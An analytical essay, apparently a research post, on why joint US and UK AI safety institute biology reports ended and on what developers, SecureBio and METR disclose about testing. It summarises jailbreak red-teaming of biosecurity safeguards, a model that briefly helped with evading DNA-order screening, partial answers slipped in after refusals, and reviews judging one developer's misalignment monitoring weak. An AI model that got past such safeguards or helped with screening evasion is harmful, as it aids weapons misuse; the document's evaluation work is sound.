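The change of government best explains why the joint reports stopped while testing went on. The timing fits, and the change removed the order behind the institute and then its director. It also replaced a policy of favouring public safety testing with one of suspicion towards it. What CAISI did publish fits this explanation too, because the new policy gave it a reason to report weaknesses in Chinese models but not in American ones. Nobody needed to ban the joint reports. They were voluntary, took a lot of work, and needed the agreement of two governments and a company, so a third would not have happened without somebody senior who wanted it.

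The change in Washington explains the British side less well, because UK AISI could have published alone, as it later did on hacking. It had already stopped publishing biology results while the joint reports were still coming out, so when those reports ended, the only biology results the public lost were American.

Staff shortages probably contributed to the gap in early 2025, when people were leaving and those who stayed were worried about their jobs. A report of more than 40 pages takes time that a small team could spend on the next test. But CAISI was writing public evaluations again by September 2025, so a shortage can't explain the whole gap.

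It is harder to judge whether the reports stopped because the companies withheld consent. That explanation fits the pattern of publication very well, because CAISI published on models that it could test without permission and published nothing on those that it couldn't. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic had both accepted publication in 2024. They may have changed their minds after seeing the published results, particularly Anthropic, whose safeguards had failed. Nobody has reported that they did, and OpenAI was calling for a stronger CAISI in the week before the pause became public. The renegotiated agreements might settle the question, but nobody has published them.

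Secrecy is the best-documented explanation from June 2026 onward, but by then almost 18 months had passed since the o1 report, and secrecy explains that earlier gap less well. The institute was already working more closely with security agencies through TRAINS in November 2024. But two of those agencies helped with the biology tests on o1, and US AISI still published the results.

Hazardous findings could explain why the institutes stopped publishing on biology, but not why they also dropped the chapters on hacking and software. Models kept getting better at biology, and a finding that was safe to publish in 2024 might not have been safe a year later. Anthropic also gave up on LAB-Bench in February 2025, just when US AISI would have been preparing a third biology chapter, and some of the replacements US AISI had suggested are more sensitive. US AISI might have found that it could no longer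 learn much from its harmless questions and that its useful ones were too dangerous to describe.

The shift in focus to hacking came too late to explain why the joint reports stopped. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and the executive order followed in June. The shift has probably made a new biology report less likely since then, because the officials who now control American testing are mostly responsible for cybersecurity, and the only joint publication of 2026 was about hacking.

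## What developers and a private evaluator say about biological tests

Since the joint reports ended, the public has learned about biological tests of particular models mostly from the models' developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two institutes in September 2025, and both report their own biological tests in system cards. The other main source is SecureBio, a private biosecurity organisation that tests some models before release and publishes the scores.

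### OpenAI on the British tests of its safeguards

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the more detailed of the two accounts. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with CAISI for more than a year to test its models in several subjects, including biology and chemistry, but it gave no results. The CAISI findings it described concern the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over a session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

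The biological part of the account describes UK AISI's search for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025. UK AISI's staff continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting OpenAI's staff about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again.

OpenAI gave the testers far more than any customer gets:

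- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
- versions of its models with some guardrails removed
- its internal guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations
- tests with some protections switched off, including the system that bans accounts

UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to fix how it enforced its policies, and some to retrain its classifiers, the AI filters that look for dangerous content. OpenAI did not say how many of the reports led to a fix.

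This is a much closer look at biological safeguards than either joint report offered. But OpenAI did not publish a measure of how much the safeguards improved, such as the hours an expert needed to find a jailbreak in May and in August. UK AISI published figures of that kind three months later in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it did not name the models, so outside readers can't tell whether OpenAI made one of them. Those figures may be the closest thing to UK AISI's own account of the testing.

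OpenAI's account also doesn't clearly separate UK AISI's opinion from its own. OpenAI reported the institute's view that the safeguards were "substantially strengthened" over the course of the work. It added that, by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. UK AISI may agree with that prediction, but OpenAI didn't attribute it to the institute. Because account bans were switched off, the tests couldn't show whether a ban would have come in time. The same passage implies that the testers were still finding universal jailbreaks near the end, which fits UK AISI's later statement that it had found one in every system it tested.

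OpenAI argued that ongoing work of this kind can go deeper than a single pre-release test. That is probably true for finding and fixing flaws, but ongoing work is less useful for informing the public, because the safeguards keep changing during testing and there is no natural point to stop and write a report.

### When the tested company reports the findings

A company that describes its tester's findings can choose which ones to mention, so its account can be true and still too favourable. OpenAI described two projects in which a government found flaws and the company fixed them. It left out the results of more than a year of American capability tests, which might have been harder to present as a success.

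However, UK AISI could contradict a company that misreported its findings. A false statement about a product's safety may also carry legal risk, since many countries have laws against misleading customers or investors. OpenAI is very unlikely to have invented the dozen vulnerability reports.

But these deterrents work best when a claim is specific. UK AISI could easily show that it had sent three reports instead of a dozen, but it could hardly prove that the safeguards were only moderately strengthened. An institute that contradicts a company also risks losing the permission it needs to test that company's next model.

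Legal risk hasn't always been enough to prevent deception in other industries either. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions testing and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

### Anthropic's shorter account

Anthropic was much briefer about the governments' work. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) covers it in one sentence, in which the company says it "benefited immensely" from voluntary collaborations and pre-deployment testing with CAISI and UK AISI. Anthropic did not name any model, describe the access given to the institutes or report any findings.

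The post gives more detail on Anthropic's own tests. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below experts to scoring well above them on a virology troubleshooting test. In planning trials like the earlier one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people using Claude 4 models wrote much better plans, with fewer critical failures, than people with only the internet.

Anthropic also disclosed a 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The trial found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for Claude to help. Anthropic wrote that it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, presumably the trial with 153 novices that Hong and colleagues later published.

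Anthropic reasonably published a null result from eight people along with the more alarming planning trials. The company also argued in the post that developers should publish their dangerous-capability results, but did not say whether that should extend to the results governments obtain from the same models.

### System cards from September 2025 to November 2026

System cards can give more detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month as the blog post, has a separate UK AISI section under alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic itself ran all the tests scored in the section on biological results, though outside organisations such as SecureBio built several of them.

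The card reveals the most about a different government tester, the National Nuclear Security Administration (part of the US Department of Energy), which has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic does not publish the results. So even the company couldn't tell the public much about the findings. A classified biological test might well work the same way, and then a company's silence about the details would not mean that it was hiding them.

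Anthropic's own biological results were fairly striking:

- On two long virology tasks, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 and 0.88. Anthropic treats anything above 0.8 as a sign that a model needs ASL-3 safeguards.
- On SecureBio's virology questions, it scored 39.7%, against an expert average of 22.1%.
- On four LAB-Bench sets, it reached or beat the human baseline on three, without search or bioinformatics tools.

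Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 with ASL-3 safeguards. It skipped uplift trials and outside expert probing because similar scores on automated tests had already put earlier models at that level. This is a sensible way to decide which safeguards to use, but it leaves readers without direct evidence of how much the model would help a person.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) named UK AISI in two headings, one for tests of alignment and the other for tests of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. The card opens with the seven things OpenAI considered most important to know about the launch's safety. The first is that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, and none of the seven is about biological capability.

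OpenAI's latest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out on 17 November with separate chapters on the biological tests for its "High" and "Critical" levels. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, puts the biological material at about 16 pages and picks out three tests that were new to him. In one, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses each experiment would support. The results were unpublished, so the model couldn't simply have memorised them. In another, the model had to invent new methods for computational biology. In the third, an outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms the model could carry out alone.

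Anthropic made a more worrying judgement in a June 2026 card, where it treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not as having crossed its higher threshold, for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is Anthropic's own judgement, and a published government opinion would be useful on such a close call.

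The British government couldn't have formed one for the next version before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. According to IT Pro, it had given access to similar American organisations but not to UK AISI. Anthropic reported in the model's card that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. That result covers many kinds of harm, not just biology.

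The latest version, Mythos 5.2, followed in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its system card, including the section on biological threats, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Most people can use only Fable 5.2, the same model with strong biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos itself. For them, the model's underlying ability therefore matters more than how well Fable refuses.

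### A checklist for company reports

STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, meant to make company reports easier to judge. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and marked it, how they elicited the model's best performance, what the model scored, what they compared the score with, and how they interpreted the result. STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a report could meet every criterion even if the test itself was useless.

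One criterion in STREAM is whether a report describes any notable disagreement over what the results mean. If a government tester had reached a different conclusion from the company's, a company that followed this criterion would have to disclose it.

McCaslin and colleagues also recommend that a company leave dangerous details out of its report, show them to an independent body such as one of the institutes, and print a statement from that body. OpenAI came close to this in its account of the British tests, but it paraphrased UK AISI's view instead of quoting it. UK AISI could have done something similar in 2024 by stating whether its unpublished biology results agreed with the American ones, which would have revealed very little.

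In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the standard. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

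Their tally uses 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives (a person or an AI model marks the answers, for example). Taking the best example of each from any of the three reports, they found:

- 16 criteria at least partly met, eight of them fully
- seven criteria that no report met

Individual tests did considerably worse. On their best-reported tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

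The missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio used a harder format that required the models to find every correct answer, the newer model, o3, scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind left out the human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest.

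No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. The last omission is probably the most serious, as the later card for Sonnet 4.5 shows. Anthropic used six computational biology tasks to check that the model didn't need safeguards above ASL-3, and set a lower threshold for each, below which an average score would count as reassuring. The model was clearly below the threshold on only three of the six, yet Anthropic concluded that it was "well below" the level of concern overall. That may be right, since some high scores probably came from answers the model had seen before, but a reader can't tell how many tasks the model would have had to do well on for Anthropic to reach a different conclusion.

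The study has limits. All three of its authors had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before the standard existed. The study also left out uplift trials and expert probing, which provide some of the most useful evidence in company reports. Counting criteria gives a missing sample question the same weight as a missing human baseline, though the baseline usually matters more.

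### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block biological content, though the model could still refuse requests. SecureBio published the results under its own name.

It gave the later version four sets of questions:

| Test | What it covers | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
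| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% ± 0.3 | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Essential laboratory methods | 56.2% ± 0.5 | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with especially worrying viruses | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% ± 0.6 | 4.9% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on all four tests, except for one expert on World Class Bio who had answered only two questions. The experts often answered only part of a test, usually the questions in their own field, so their scores and the model's are often not based on the same set of questions.

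Comparing models is harder, because some refuse many of the questions. SecureBio therefore also calculates a corrected score, which counts only the questions a model answers. A model that refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets 8 of the other 10 right has a corrected score of 80%, although a user would have got only 8 correct answers, and those 10 questions may have been the easy ones. Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, so the result is weak evidence that it knew more.

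The results were less conclusive on agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools to complete a job. GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on tasks involving DNA design and a laboratory robot, but it didn't beat the best earlier models. On nine protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions.

In some of those refusals, the model declined the request and offered a safer alternative, but then included part of the answer to the original request. SecureBio's staff found this by reading what the model wrote after refusing. A tester who only counted refusals would have overestimated the model's safety.

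Three biologists with PhDs also spent about 22 hours talking to the two versions. They found that the model usually gave only general advice in response to dangerous requests, though the wording of a request could weaken its refusals. They thought this probably limited how much the model could help beginners, but that it might still help experienced people. SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks and was unsure whether a determined user could get past the safeguards.

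Compared with the biology chapters of the 2024 joint reports, this is a good deal more informative about risk:

| | Joint reports, 2024 | SecureBio on GPT-5.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scores | Bars in a chart | Exact figures with margins |
| Subject | Ordinary molecular biology | Ordinary biology and dangerous viruses |
| Questions | Public | SecureBio's own |
| Human comparison | Expert scores, adjusted for skipped questions | Share of experts the model outscored |
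| Overall view of biological risk | None | Possible help to experts remains a critical concern |

One clear advantage of the joint reports is that outsiders can repeat the tests. SecureBio wrote its own tests, and although the big companies share the virology set through the Frontier Model Forum, ordinary readers have to trust the scores. SecureBio also did not measure uplift, so its experts still have to judge whether a model that can answer the questions would help a person.

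### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio has continued to publish test reports. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access to OpenAI's newest model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

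GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, and did worse than its predecessor on two of the other test sets. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability. Its most important finding was that, with the outer filters off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests for help getting around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, whereas earlier versions of OpenAI's models had refused all of them.

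SecureBio told OpenAI about the weakness, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused 100% of the requests. With the full public safeguards on, the model had already refused every request, so ordinary users probably never encountered the weakness. SecureBio still considered the fix important, because someone might bypass the filters and trusted customers may have them switched off.

OpenAI's account of the British tests also describes an outside tester finding a weakness and the company repairing it. But this tester published its findings, including one figure from before the repair and one from after.

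SecureBio's summary appeared on 2 December. The day before, the British government had published its own tests of the same model in UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covered hacking. A private organisation can fill part of the gap on biology, but it relies on the same voluntary access as UK AISI. It also lacks information about the plans and intentions of people who might want a weapon, which Anthropic said in its post on biological risk that governments know best.

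## What outsiders could infer from the published statements

Readers have to trust SecureBio's scores because they can't see most of its questions. Anyone who doubted the American biology results in the two joint reports could rerun the test, but almost no outsider can check UK AISI's statement in the same reports about the findings it withheld.

### What the joint reports support

From the two biology chapters, a careful reader could conclude that:

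- with Python tools, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly better than human experts at questions about DNA and protein sequences, and o1 came close to them
- both models did worse than the experts at fixing laboratory protocols and reading figures, and about as well at reading tables
- o1 was, on the whole, about as good as the best models already released
- ordinary software and repeated attempts raised some of the scores

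The same reader could not tell:

- whether either model would give a person any uplift in a laboratory
- what either model knew about biological weapons
- whether either model was safe to release
- what UK AISI had found, or whether it agreed with US AISI

Readers need little trust in US AISI to believe the first list, because the institute used public questions, described its scoring and named the software packages it gave the models. In the November report, US AISI and UK AISI also printed the exact name of the model Anthropic sold access to, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, and the randomness setting they used for its answers. Anyone with a paid account could ask that model the same 1,166 questions while Anthropic offered it.

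A wrong score would therefore have been easy to expose, so US AISI had a strong reason to get the scores right even if nobody checked. Anthropic later ran most of the same questions, and its results are the reason to suspect that US AISI understated the model's ability.

The o1 results are harder to check. US AISI and UK AISI gave the names used to access all four reference models but not the o1 version they tested, which had trouble using tools. Someone who reran the questions on the public o1 and got a higher score couldn't tell whether US AISI had made a mistake or OpenAI had improved the model.

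Public questions also have a drawback, because a model may have seen them during training. UK AISI gave this as one reason for writing private hacking tasks. If the models had seen LAB-Bench questions in training, their scores overstate their ability.

### How far chance could move a score

Suppose a model can answer exactly half of all the questions anyone could write about molecular cloning. A test with 33 of those questions will sometimes happen to include more that it can answer, and sometimes fewer. The standard error measures how far the score typically strays from the true figure for this reason. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, it is:

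√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

At 50% accuracy on 33 questions, that gives √(0.5 × 0.5 / 33) = 0.087, or 8.7 percentage points. On 600 questions it gives 2.0 points. The same sum for all five question sets shows how unequal they are:

| Question set | Questions | Standard error at 50% | Range that covers about 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloningScenarios | 33 | 8.7 points | 33% to 67% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 4.8 points | 41% to 59% |
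| FigQA | 181 | 3.7 points | 43% to 57% |
| TableQA | 244 | 3.2 points | 44% to 56% |
| SeqQA | 600 | 2.0 points | 46% to 54% |

The error bars in both reports extend one standard error each way, which covers only about two-thirds of samples. Doubling them gives the more usual 95%.

A comparison of two models is subject to the error in both scores. If both score around 50% on the cloning questions, the standard error of the gap between them is √(8.7² + 8.7²), or 12.3 points. The gap has to reach about 24 points, or eight of the 33 questions, before it is unlikely to be due to chance. On SeqQA, a gap of about 6 points is enough.

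On a small test, "comparable" means only that the tester found no clear difference, which is much weaker than showing that there isn't one. Suppose one model can answer 50% of cloning questions and another can answer 65%. A test with 33 questions would detect that large difference only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, an honest tester could report that the models were comparable. The same gap would be unmistakable on SeqQA.

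Both models answered the same questions, so readers could compare them more precisely if they had the results for each question. They could then look only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there were nine of these, and model A got seven right and model B got two. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that favourable to A about 9% of the time, which is the chance of getting seven or more heads in nine coin tosses. US AISI published results for each challenge in its November hacking tests, but not for each question in biology.

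Scores can also rise steadily even when each new model is judged comparable to the last. If each model scores 4 points higher than the one before on SeqQA, no single gain will be clearly distinguishable from chance, but five such gains add up to 20 points. The institutes partly guarded against this by including older models in their comparisons. They compared o1 with GPT-4o and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as well as the upgraded Sonnet, which was only six weeks old.

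Claims that a model matched or beat experts have the same weakness. When US AISI took o1's most common answer from 20 attempts, o1 matched the experts at cloning. But if both scored about 50%, o1 could really have been some 20 points better or worse than them. The upgraded Sonnet's lead over the experts on SeqQA was measured on far more questions, but US AISI called it slight, and a lead of less than about 6 points could be luck. Findings that a model was far below the experts are less vulnerable to this kind of error.

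The official summaries give readers little warning of this. NIST warned that smaller differences might fall within the margins of error, and US AISI and UK AISI repeated the warning for o1, but neither summary gives the margins. Both summaries begin their biology findings by comparing the tested model with others, although both technical reports caution that this "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities".

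### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

The error bars cover only the uncertainty that comes from which questions were in the test. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that the bars do not reflect how the results might change with a different agent design, meaning the instructions and software around the model. Adding more questions would reduce the uncertainty from question selection but not the uncertainty from agent design.

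The second kind also tends to lower scores, since clumsy instructions and missing tools rarely raise them. UK AISI acknowledged this in the hacking chapter on o1, where it wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of the model's capabilities in the time it had. Nothing suggests that US AISI had more time for biology.

An example with invented numbers shows how much thorough testing matters. Of 100 models that are weak at biology, 95 get a low score. Of 100 strong models, 40 also get a low score, because the test was rushed and the testers hadn't worked out how to get the best from them. A model with a low score then has a 70% chance of being weak (95 out of 135). If the testers had been thorough and only five strong models had scored low, the chance would be 95% (95 out of 100).

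A high score is stronger evidence than a low one, because testers can't draw out an ability that a model doesn't have, though memorised answers can look like ability. Sonnet's high score on DNA sequences is therefore better evidence of what it could do than its low score on cloning is of what it couldn't. A model that really was weak on LAB-Bench might still have known a great deal about weapons.

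### What the British silence is worth

UK AISI's decision to withhold its findings is also evidence. Readers might infer that the institute hid something alarming or that it was only being routinely cautious. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what they must assume to reach either conclusion.

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Imagine 100 tests like the British ones, with worrying findings in 20 and harmless findings in 80. Assume that the institute always withholds worrying findings. The answer then depends on how often it withholds harmless ones:

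| Harmless findings withheld | Worrying tests withheld | Harmless tests withheld | Chance that a withheld finding is worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 20 | 16 | 20 out of 36, or 56% |
| 80% of the time | 20 | 64 | 20 out of 84, or 24% |
| Always | 20 | 80 | 20 out of 100, or 20% |

If UK AISI usually publishes reassuring findings, readers are right to be suspicious when it publishes nothing, because its silence raises the chance of a worrying finding from 20% to 56%. If it usually withholds reassuring findings too, its silence barely changes that chance, and if it always withholds them, readers learn nothing from its silence.

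The middle row also applies to a reader who isn't sure how the institute decides. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that it withholds every biological finding on a named model, and a 25% chance that it decides case by case and withholds only 20% of the harmless ones. A harmless finding then has an 80% chance of staying private (75% + 25% × 20%), so she should put the chance of a worrying finding at 24%.

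There are reasons to think that UK AISI withholds most harmless findings. It didn't publish its results on Google's Gemini Ultra, though TIME's sources said the test had found no significant new risks. The test covered more than biology, but it is the best available example of UK AISI withholding reassuring results.

The later record supports the same conclusion. Suppose UK AISI has tested ten well-known models for biological risk, a cautious figure for an institute that has tested more than 30 systems. If each model had a 20% chance of a worrying result, and the institute published 80% of its harmless findings and none of its worrying ones, the chance that it would have published nothing on any of the ten is about 1 in 27,000. If it published only 20% of its harmless findings, the chance is 17%. If it never published any, the chance is 100%.

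This calculation overstates the evidence for a general rule of withholding results because it treats the ten results as unrelated. AI models improve together, so the later results may all have been worrying, and the institute could have withheld each one for that reason. A reader in December 2024 also had only two cases of silence to consider. Still, the record fits a habit of withholding all results better than a habit of publishing reassuring ones.

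The assumption that UK AISI always withholds worrying findings could also be wrong. If it warned the public about half of them and withheld 80% of harmless findings, its silence would lower the estimated chance of a worrying finding from 20% to about 14%. But it could warn the developer and other parts of government privately, so it had little need to warn the public.

The sentence about unpublished findings should have changed a reader's opinion of either model only slightly. The institute's own pooled results give a stronger reason for concern, because by mid-2024 at least one model had outperformed the institute's experts at troubleshooting experiments.

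### When people should read something into silence

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where sellers know more than buyers about the goods. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the basic argument in 1981.

Suppose inspectors give every bakery a hygiene score from 0 to 5, and each bakery chooses whether to display its score in the window. Bakeries with a 5 display theirs. Customers then know that a bakery with an empty window has a 4 at best, and on average something lower. Bakeries with a 4 don't want to be mistaken for worse ones, so they display their scores too. The same reasoning applies to the 3s and so on down, until only bakeries with a 0 have nothing to gain from a sign and customers can treat an empty window as proof of a bad score.

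This process, called unravelling, depends on several conditions:

- The bakery wants customers to think well of it.
- Customers know that it has a score.
- It can display the score at no cost, and can't fake it.
- Customers notice the empty window and think about the reason.

An empty window is only weak evidence of a bad score if some bakeries haven't been inspected yet, because a clean bakery might have no score to show. If the town bans all displays, customers learn nothing from an empty window. The ban works only if it covers good scores too, because once bakeries with a 5 can put up signs, customers can start drawing conclusions about the others.

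UK AISI clearly meets one of these conditions, because it told readers that it had findings, but it meets the others less well. It wasn't selling the models and had no obvious interest in making them look good, though it did want to keep its access. It also had possible reasons not to publish, since doing so might have revealed a hazard or upset a company. Its silence about the findings is therefore only weak evidence that they were bad.

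UK AISI never announced a general rule against publishing its biology findings, and the words "at this time" suggest a decision about one particular set of findings. Under a general rule, the decision to withhold findings would have revealed nothing about them. Spokespeople for intelligence agencies often refuse to confirm or deny any operation, including ones that never happened, for this reason. If they issued denials whenever the truth was harmless, people would take "no comment" as confirmation. Because UK AISI announced no such rule, readers have to guess from the record how it decides what to publish.

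The theory fits the companies better. Anthropic and OpenAI were selling the models, they had seen the institutes' initial findings, and a favourable government opinion would have been worth quoting. Yet neither company reported any of the findings. Their silence would be a mildly bad sign, except that the institutes had a policy of not endorsing models, so the companies may have had nothing favourable to quote. The companies' agreements may also have prevented them from quoting anything.

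### How readers took the November report

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was alarmed that the upgraded Sonnet, when given tools, could match and sometimes beat human experts at handling DNA and protein sequences, and that public jailbreaks had got past its safeguards in most cases. "Dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms are a terrible combination," it wrote. It compared the situation to biologists offering terrorists free help designing a virus, and argued that any other industry would recall a product that failed such tests.

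Both facts are in the official summary, but they don't support a conclusion this strong. The group mentioned the one question set on which the model beat the experts and left out the three on which it did much worse. The test covered ordinary laboratory work, and working out how long a piece of DNA will be falls far short of designing a virus.

The tests had no pass mark, so the model could not have failed them. The institutes' disclaimer applies to claims that the model is dangerous as well as claims that it is safe. NIST also pointed out that developers may have other ways to prevent misuse, so the safeguard results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks".

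The group was right that the institutes expected users to find more ways around the safeguards than the institutes had found in their limited time. Anthropic's later comparison suggests that, about half the time, the upgraded Sonnet answered questions about biological weapons better than specialists did. The group may therefore have been more accurate in its view of the model than the report justified. The group's main recommendation, that Congress should formally authorise US AISI, is reasonable on either reading.

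Outsiders also could not safely infer from the official wording that releasing o1 added no danger. In their web summary of the December tests, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that o1 "largely demonstrated performance on par with the reference models". An attacker gains little from a new model that is no better than one he already has, but the test results support that reasoning only if the tests measured the abilities an attacker needs. Nobody had published results from this exercise on weapons knowledge or uplift for o1 or the reference models.

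MLex published the most careful reaction, and one of the quickest, on the afternoon the November report came out. It told subscribers that both institutes had tested the model's biological capabilities but that "only the US results are published", and it did not speculate about the reason.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Two cases from late 2026 show how people can say something useful about evidence that they can't publish. Neither concerns biology.

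*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The three reviewers work at METR and had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one.

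They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and training. They also said that some of the withheld examples had led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Readers of the public report still can't see the examples, but they now know that the examples should lower their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. They lack this kind of information about the British biology findings.

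Jurkovic and colleagues also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. The veto would be a serious problem if the review were full of praise, because readers would wonder about reviews that never appeared. This review is critical, which makes it more credible, although its publication doesn't rule out that Anthropic has blocked others.

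METR had developed the practice earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a "redaction summary statement". In it, METR says that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

A statement like this can also show readers that they are missing a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR had secured the right to disclose this removal, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the removed material was hard even to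 describe.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed with the company. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A reader still has to trust METR's judgement, and Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this isn't good enough. She writes about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure and about which companies don't make standard claims that an outsider could prove false. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" such claims. METR's experience supports her, because it found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached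 a different conclusion from it.

The objection applies to biology too, though less strongly. US AISI didn't know what o1's scores meant for real-world risk, so a British statement that o1 posed little danger would also have required much judgement. But some biological findings, such as a score or a comparison with experts, are quite definite. Full transparency may also not be possible where a finding would help someone make a weapon. In that case, the realistic alternative to a vague statement about secret evidence is a more precise one.

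### A secret discovery in cryptography

The British government made a much more precise statement on 3 December 2026. The day before, the US National Security Agency had warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. It gave no details, and it wasn't clear whether the warning was about research Anthropic had just published. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the warning was not about Anthropic's research. He would not name the algorithms but said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid."

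These statements rule out several possibilities without helping anyone break a code. "New" means the warning wasn't about an old weakness, and "valid" means it wasn't a false alarm. Whitehouse also said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

He also said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred to the NSA any questions about who made it. This is useful to know, but it weakens his confirmation. Martin's article doesn't mention any British check of the mathematics, so the confirmation may depend partly on American work.

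Whitehouse had a reason to stress the discovery. His agency wants organisations to move their most important systems to newer encryption by the end of 2030, and he used the occasion to insist that the deadlines "aren't optional". But he also told people not to worry about their bank accounts, which he would hardly have done if he had wanted to frighten them into action, and his agency did not bring the deadlines forward.

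Statements like this are easier to make about cryptography, where an attack on a code either works or doesn't, and experts agree on how to check. They don't agree on how to measure the help a chatbot gives a would-be attacker in a laboratory. The public could also act on the warning by switching to newer encryption, but has no equivalent protection against a virus. Still, UK AISI could have said just as definitely whether its experts had outscored a model, without releasing any questions.

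### The statements side by side

The four questions about public attestations apply to all of these statements. The last column covers whether a different result would have led to a different statement, and the best answer is that it would have.

| Statement | What it asserts | Who made it | Evidence they saw | Had the result been different |
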